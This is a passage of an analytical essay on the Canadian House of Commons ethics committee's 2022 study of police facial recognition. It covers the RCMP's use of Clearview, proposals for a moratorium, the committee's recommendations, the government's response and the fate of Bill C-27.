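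Mustafa Farooq, president of the National Council of Canadian Muslims, said people regularly called his organization about surveillance at rallies by the RCMP or Canada's intelligence service. He said officers had taken pictures at peaceful rallies, though he did not necessarily know what they did with the pictures. Sage denied that the RCMP used any FRT for mass surveillance. Therrien had no reason to doubt the RCMP, but found its description of when it uses FRT rather ambiguous.

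The disagreement was partly about what "mass surveillance" means. Sage did not think that using FRT was in itself mass surveillance, even when officers searched Clearview's three billion images. That view is understandable, since an officer trying to identify one victim has a narrow purpose, but the search works only because a company has already collected the faces of people whom nobody suspects. McSorley applied the term to collection as well, including the RCMP's gathering of information about people online and keeping it in databases. Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's privacy commissioner, said that regulators were worried about mass surveillance whether police did it themselves or a company did it for them.

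The broader meaning makes more sense for a ban. If Parliament prohibited only live tracking with street cameras, police could pay a company to collect photos of everyone's face and then describe each search as targeted. Under the broader meaning, the ban would probably not cover Toronto's mug-shot searches, because police had a reason to arrest the people in the database. Those searches could still be unfair.

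### Undisclosed police use

McPhail told Bains that several Canadian forces, including Vancouver's, were using algorithmic policing tools "quietly, under the radar", generally without telling the public when they bought or began using them. She called this "a real crisis of accountability", based partly on her difficulty getting records through access-to-information requests, most of them about FRT. The RCMP's own evidence supported her, though her difficulty alone would not prove a crisis, since police sometimes have good reasons to withhold records.

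The RCMP at first denied using Clearview. Sage then told the committee that Clearview's software was the only FRT the force had used, but Boudreau said the force had used facial recognition "for a very long time". According to ETHI's report, the RCMP wrote in July 2022, after the hearings, to correct its testimony and disclose two more tools with facial recognition, Spotlight and Traffic Jam, which help police find victims of sexual exploitation and human trafficking. Neither had gone through the RCMP's new program for assessing technologies. The committee wrote that RCMP officials had been "very reluctant" to give complete answers.

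McSorley gave another example, the RCMP's contract with IntelCenter, an American company offering facial recognition and more than 700,000 images of people it associated with terrorism. Sage said this was only an internal trial, which ended in March 2018 when the force learned that the software was not approved for operational use. McSorley also said that Canada's intelligence service would not confirm whether it used FRT.

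These cases explain why the committee included free trials in Recommendation 5, which asked the government to make federal institutions disclose any acquisition of FRT or other algorithmic tools, subject to national security concerns. Under that rule, the public might have learned much earlier that the RCMP was using Clearview. IntelCenter could still have stayed secret under the national security exception, since the software was for identifying terrorists.

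In Recommendation 6, the committee asked for a public registry of all algorithmic tools used by "any entity operating in Canada", again subject to national security concerns. Taken literally, this would include a small business's spam filter, and a registry that size would be expensive to maintain and hard to search. In the March hearing, McSorley made the more practical suggestion that a government agency keep a directory of the algorithmic and biometric tools that federal agencies use, especially for surveillance.

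In Recommendation 10, the committee asked for "robust policy measures" on FRT in the public sector. It said these "could include" advance public notice and comment, consultation with marginalized groups, and independent oversight. This falls well short of the law McPhail wanted, because the government could adopt a policy with none of these measures.

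## The moratorium and the law that would end it

McPhail wanted police to stop their targeted uses of FRT until Parliament passed a law that met four conditions. According to ETHI's transcript, the law would have to provide a clear legal framework for using the technology, include rigorous accountability and transparency provisions, require independent oversight, and create effective means of enforcement.

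The RCMP's use of Clearview shows what each condition might change. A clear framework would have settled whether officers could search a database of scraped photos. Transparency rules would have required the force to disclose its licences. The RCMP had not checked the software itself, and independent oversight would have brought in an outside reviewer. With real enforcement, the Privacy Commissioner could have ordered the RCMP to stop instead of recommending changes.

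A moratorium on these terms has no fixed end date, so police would lose the technology indefinitely if Parliament never agreed on a law. But a moratorium would give police and vendors a reason to press for rules. Without one, they have little reason to do so, and delay benefits whoever is already using FRT.

### The law McPhail had in mind

McPhail wanted the single data protection law for government and business to be based on human rights. A regulator applying it could ask whether a system discriminates or discourages protest, as well as whether it stores images securely.

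Quebec already had a version of the biometrics law McPhail would have preferred. Poitras, the head of its privacy regulator, described it to ETHI in May 2022. Organizations must report every biometric database to the regulator, get express consent before using biometrics to identify someone, and destroy the data once they have confirmed the person's identity. The regulator can suspend a database or order its destruction. Poitras wanted a broader law because these obligations apply only when an organization uses biometrics to verify identity, so software that guesses a shopper's age or mood might not be covered.

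Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law has proved useful even without action by a regulator. According to ETHI's report, the ACLU used it to sue Clearview. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private entities in the United States access to its database and to stop selling to Illinois police for five years.

As a first step, McPhail suggested that members look at a U.S. Senate bill, S.3284, the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act. She said it would set up a congressional commission to create guidelines for the technology. According to ETHI's report, it would also have stopped government use until rules were in place, which is close to McPhail's own plan. The bill is a discouraging precedent, though, because it dated from February 2020, never got past a Senate committee, and expired with that Congress in January 2021, more than a year before McPhail recommended it.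 Khoo proposed a Canadian equivalent, in which a national commission or judicial inquiry would study the constitutional and human rights questions during the pause.

### Whom the moratorium would bind

McPhail described the moratorium's scope differently as the hearing went on. In her opening statement, she applied it to targeted uses, "particularly in a policing context". She agreed when Fergus asked about banning any public or private use until a framework existed. When Saks asked whom it would bind, McPhail put police and national security agencies first, because their mistakes can be "literally life-altering". She then said a general moratorium would be beneficial, because private vendors sell the technology to those agencies but follow different privacy rules.

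That is a good reason to include companies that sell to police, but not to stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces, which her answer to Fergus would also cover. A pause limited to one-to-many searches and to sales to police and security agencies would have dealt with most of her concern.

When Saks asked whether a moratorium could work, McPhail compared it to pandemic rules, which not everyone followed. She said a measure could be necessary even if it was not fully effective, because people's Charter rights were at risk every day that facial recognition was used without safeguards.

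She was right that partial compliance is better than none. But anyone can see a shop ignoring a mask rule, while a police search leaves no trace the public can see. A legal moratorium would still have some effect on secret use. An officer would have to break the law to start a free trial, and defence lawyers would have grounds to challenge any evidence from it.

Witnesses also cited existing moratoriums. Bhandari told the committee that at least 23 American cities had halted police or government use of facial recognition. Farooq told ETHI on 5 May 2022 that, to the best of his knowledge, Vancouver police had imposed a moratorium on themselves after complaints, but that people still worried about whether police forces do what they say. When Khalid asked him how a national moratorium would be enforced, Farooq said only that it would probably need a change in law or regulation, and offered to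 suggest wording later.

### A commissioner without binding powers

McPhail told Saks that one purpose of the moratorium was to give the government time to fix a major gap, the federal Privacy Commissioner's lack of power to issue binding orders.

After his June 2021 finding against the RCMP, Therrien gave the force 12 months to carry out his recommendations, which included training officers and setting up a system to check new technology. On 2 May 2022 he told members that the RCMP would probably miss the deadline, though he saw "a genuine effort". Bezan asked whether the RCMP or Clearview had faced any penalty, and Therrien said he knew of none. He said he had recommended many times that Parliament make his office's rulings binding.

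The same gap makes a moratorium harder to impose, because Parliament would have to pass one law to stop police from using facial recognition while it wrote another setting out when they could use it.

### The case against a moratorium

Larter thought this would be wasted effort. He told the committee that any initiative takes a lot of time and Parliament should spend that time on regulation, beginning with the police. Besides independent testing, he wanted the law to prohibit indiscriminate mass surveillance and make police publish their policies on FRT.

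Larter's point about time is reasonable, but a law that only suspends use could be very short, while a comprehensive one might take years. Microsoft also had its own moratorium on selling facial recognition to local police in the United States, mainly because that country had no broad privacy law. Larter said the policy did not extend to Canada, which has one. Yet everyone Therrien had consulted, including the police, agreed that Canadian law was insufficient. If weak law justified a pause in the United States, it is hard to see why it did not justify one in Canada.

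Stairs opposed a moratorium, arguing that police can weigh public safety against human rights by choosing carefully when to use the technology. The Wire Report's *Toronto Police Service, RCMP disagree with moratorium on facial recognition technology* (2022) quoted no plan by the Toronto force to stop using it. The force's restriction of the technology to major cases is a real limit, but the force and its board set it and can relax it, whereas McPhail's conditions would put it in law.

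Therrien's objection was harder to answer because he wanted much the same law as McPhail. But he opposed a complete ban while Canada waited for a new law, since police had compelling reasons to use FRT in some cases, such as serious crimes and missing children. He was not sure it should be allowed for common theft. A strict moratorium would have prevented the Clearview search that helped the RCMP find an exploited child.

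He suggested that the RCMP commit in the meantime to the principles one of its officers had described to the committee, which would require its use of facial recognition to be "targeted, time-limited and subject to verification by trained experts". He called this a "voluntary partial moratorium".

This depends heavily on trust in the RCMP. Therrien himself warned that broad principles let police interpret them to suit their interests, and "targeted" is a very broad principle. He also told members he knew of no FRT system the RCMP used other than Clearview's, but two months later the RCMP disclosed two more. A moratorium with a narrow exception for urgent cases approved by a judge would have allowed the search for a missing child without relying on trusting the RCMP.

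### What the commissioners proposed

On the day Therrien testified, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners published a joint proposal for a law on police use of FRT. It had four elements:

1. The law would define the purposes for which police may use FRT and prohibit all others.
2. Each use would also have to be necessary and proportionate, meaning that police need it for their purpose and that the benefit justifies the intrusion.
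3. An independent body would oversee police use, with powers to audit and make orders. Police would have to assess privacy risks, and either get authorization for a program or give notice before using it.
4. Privacy protections would cover accuracy, transparency and how long police keep data.

Therrien said that authorizing a program is different from issuing a warrant. Police would describe a category of cases, such as searches for missing children, and the regulator would approve or reject it. Some individual searches might still need a judge's approval, but that was not the commissioners' starting point.

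### Reading Recommendation 18

The committee adopted much of this. In Recommendation 18, it asked the government to impose a federal moratorium on FRT use by "(Federal) policing services and Canadian industries" and to develop a regulatory framework. The committee described oversight almost word for word as Therrien had, but left out his example of privacy impact assessments, which it put in Recommendation 12. Recommendation 19 repeats his fourth element and adds a strategy on informed consent.

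| McPhail's condition | Commissioners' proposal | ETHI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal framework | Permitted purposes defined, others prohibited; each use necessary and proportionate | Acceptable uses defined, others prohibited (11) |
| Accountability and transparency | Impact assessments; rules on accuracy, retention and transparency | Impact assessments (12); rules on accuracy, retention and transparency (19) |
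| Independent oversight | Program authorization or advance notice; audits | The same (18) |
| Effective enforcement | Power to make orders | Power to make orders (18); penalties (4 and 16) |

The main omission from the 19 recommendations is the commissioners' second element, a requirement that each use be necessary and proportionate. Without that test, police could use FRT in any case within a permitted category, even if an officer could identify the suspect just as easily by asking a witness.

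The committee's moratorium is much narrower than the one McPhail called for. It does not cover municipal or provincial police, so Toronto's mug-shot searches could continue. It also does not mention the intelligence service or the border agency, although McPhail had named national security as a priority. In Recommendation 3, the committee instead suggested that a committee of parliamentarians with access to classified information study national security uses of the technology. The committee's conclusion called for a "national pause", which sounds broader than what it recommended.

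Two exceptions would also let police or a company use FRT, either "in confirmed consultation" with the commissioner's office or with a judge's authorization. Requiring a judge's authorization is a meaningful safeguard, and close to what Farooq's organization had asked for. Requiring consultation is a weak one, because the RCMP could ask the commissioner for advice, reject it, and arguably still comply. The Canadian Press' *MPs call for tight federal restriction on use of facial recognition technology* (2022) described this exception as "input from the privacy watchdog", and the wording guarantees little more than that.

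The recommendation also omits McPhail's central idea, that the moratorium should last until an adequate law exists. The committee asked for a moratorium and a framework, but did not make the end of the moratorium depend on the framework.

The committee also recommended clear penalties for police who break the rules (Recommendation 4). It wanted agencies to seek the commissioner's advice and file an impact assessment before adopting FRT (Recommendation 12). Federal policy already called for such assessments, but McSorley said that agencies often skipped them or kept them secret. The committee also asked the government to "strengthen" the commissioner's ability to levy meaningful penalties (Recommendation 16). The word "strengthen" was odd because the commissioner could not even issue orders.

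### Did a majority of witnesses want a moratorium?

In its summary, the committee wrote that "a majority of witnesses" had recommended a moratorium. The supporting footnote lists 11 people, including McPhail, which is one-third of the 33 witnesses the committee counted. The footnote also lists five briefs, one of them from McSorley's coalition, which he had already represented in person. Counting the other four as witnesses would bring the total to 15 out of 37, still less than half.

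The claim may be true of witnesses who took a clear position, since the report names only three opponents. Several other witnesses, such as Maslej, mainly came to explain the technology. But a minister who read only the summary would have overestimated the support for a pause.

### Reactions to the report

The CCLA called the recommendations "generally strong" and said the government should start the moratorium immediately, without waiting for legislation on FRT. It objected to the exceptions for national security, because the risk of discrimination is particularly high in areas such as border control.

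The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab was more critical of the moratorium's scope. Its 2022 paper *A Good Start* called the moratorium "unfortunately narrow" and warned that the RCMP might easily get around it by working with local police, for instance by asking a municipal force to run a search. Citizen Lab nevertheless welcomed that the moratorium included private industry, since companies can collect data for police that police could not lawfully collect themselves. Khoo, who had written much of Citizen Lab's research on policing, told The Lawyer's Daily that the moratorium was the report's most impactful recommendation.

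Philippe Dufresne, who had succeeded Therrien as Privacy Commissioner, also welcomed the report. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement from the Privacy Commissioner following release of ETHI report* (2022) lists impact assessments, stronger oversight, limits on police use and new privacy laws. It does not mention a moratorium, which is consistent with Therrien's position.

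### The government's response

In its formal response, signed by François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, the Government of Canada said it "acknowledges" Recommendation 18 but did not commit to a moratorium. It used the same verb for many other recommendations and agreed outright with only two of the 19, on disclosing the use of FRT at airports and on improving a federal directive about automated decisions.

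On police, the government argued that the Privacy Act already covered federal use of FRT, and said the justice department was reviewing the act. Options under review included mandatory impact assessments, audits, and binding "compliance agreements" between the commissioner and federal institutions. An agreement is weaker than an order because the institution has to consent to it. When asked for penalties against government institutions, the government discussed impact assessments but offered no penalties. It also noted that most Canadian police forces fall under provincial law.

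The government preferred "technology-neutral" law for industry, arguing that applying the same principles to every technology keeps the law from going out of date or holding back innovation. Therrien had already answered that neutral principles were a sensible starting point, but that the risks of FRT were high enough to need specific prohibitions as well.

A coalition of 12 organizations and 29 individuals replied in June 2023 in a letter sent by the CCLA. The signatories included the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), McPhail, who was by then at McMaster University, and four other witnesses from the study. LEAF's *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government’s response to the ETHI Report* repeats the call for a moratorium and McPhail's warning that more accurate systems could worsen discrimination. It extends that warning to homeless people, sex workers and people on income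 assistance.

The signatories argued that the federal government could do more about policing than it admitted, because the RCMP has over 700 detachments and serves more than 600 Indigenous communities. They also criticized the government's reliance on the directive on automated decisions, which exempts national security systems and anything agencies acquired before April 2020. The RCMP acquired its Clearview licences before then, so the directive would not have applied to them.

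Their comparison with Europe was less careful. They wrote that the European Union had banned police use of FRT in public spaces in 2021, but the ban was still a proposal when ETHI reported in October 2022. San Francisco was a better example, because it had banned use by police and other city agencies.

### Bill C-27 and the rules that remained

The government relied mainly on Bill C-27, which it had introduced in June 2022. The bill would have replaced PIPEDA, the private-sector privacy law, and let the commissioner issue binding orders to companies. A new tribunal could have imposed penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. A separate part of the bill would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, a term that later regulations would define.

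This would have considerably improved how the law dealt with companies like Clearview. The coalition objected that the bill gave no special protection to biometric data and let businesses use personal information without consent for certain activities. A more basic flaw for McPhail's purposes was that the bill would have barely affected the RCMP's own use of FRT, because the privacy part applied to the private sector and the AI part did not apply to government institutions.

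Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills. The justice department's review had not produced a new Privacy Act by then. That Parliament ended in March 2025 without a federal moratorium or law on FRT.

In May 2022, the privacy commissioners issued guidance for police to reduce the risks until a law was in place. Kosseim, Ontario's commissioner, told ETHI that police must first establish that they have legal authority to use FRT. They should also test for discriminatory effects, have a person review the results, destroy probe images that produce no match, publish their policies, and consult over-policed groups when they design a program. A police force that followed these rules would meet several of McPhail's concerns. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the federal commissioner could not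 order the RCMP to follow it.
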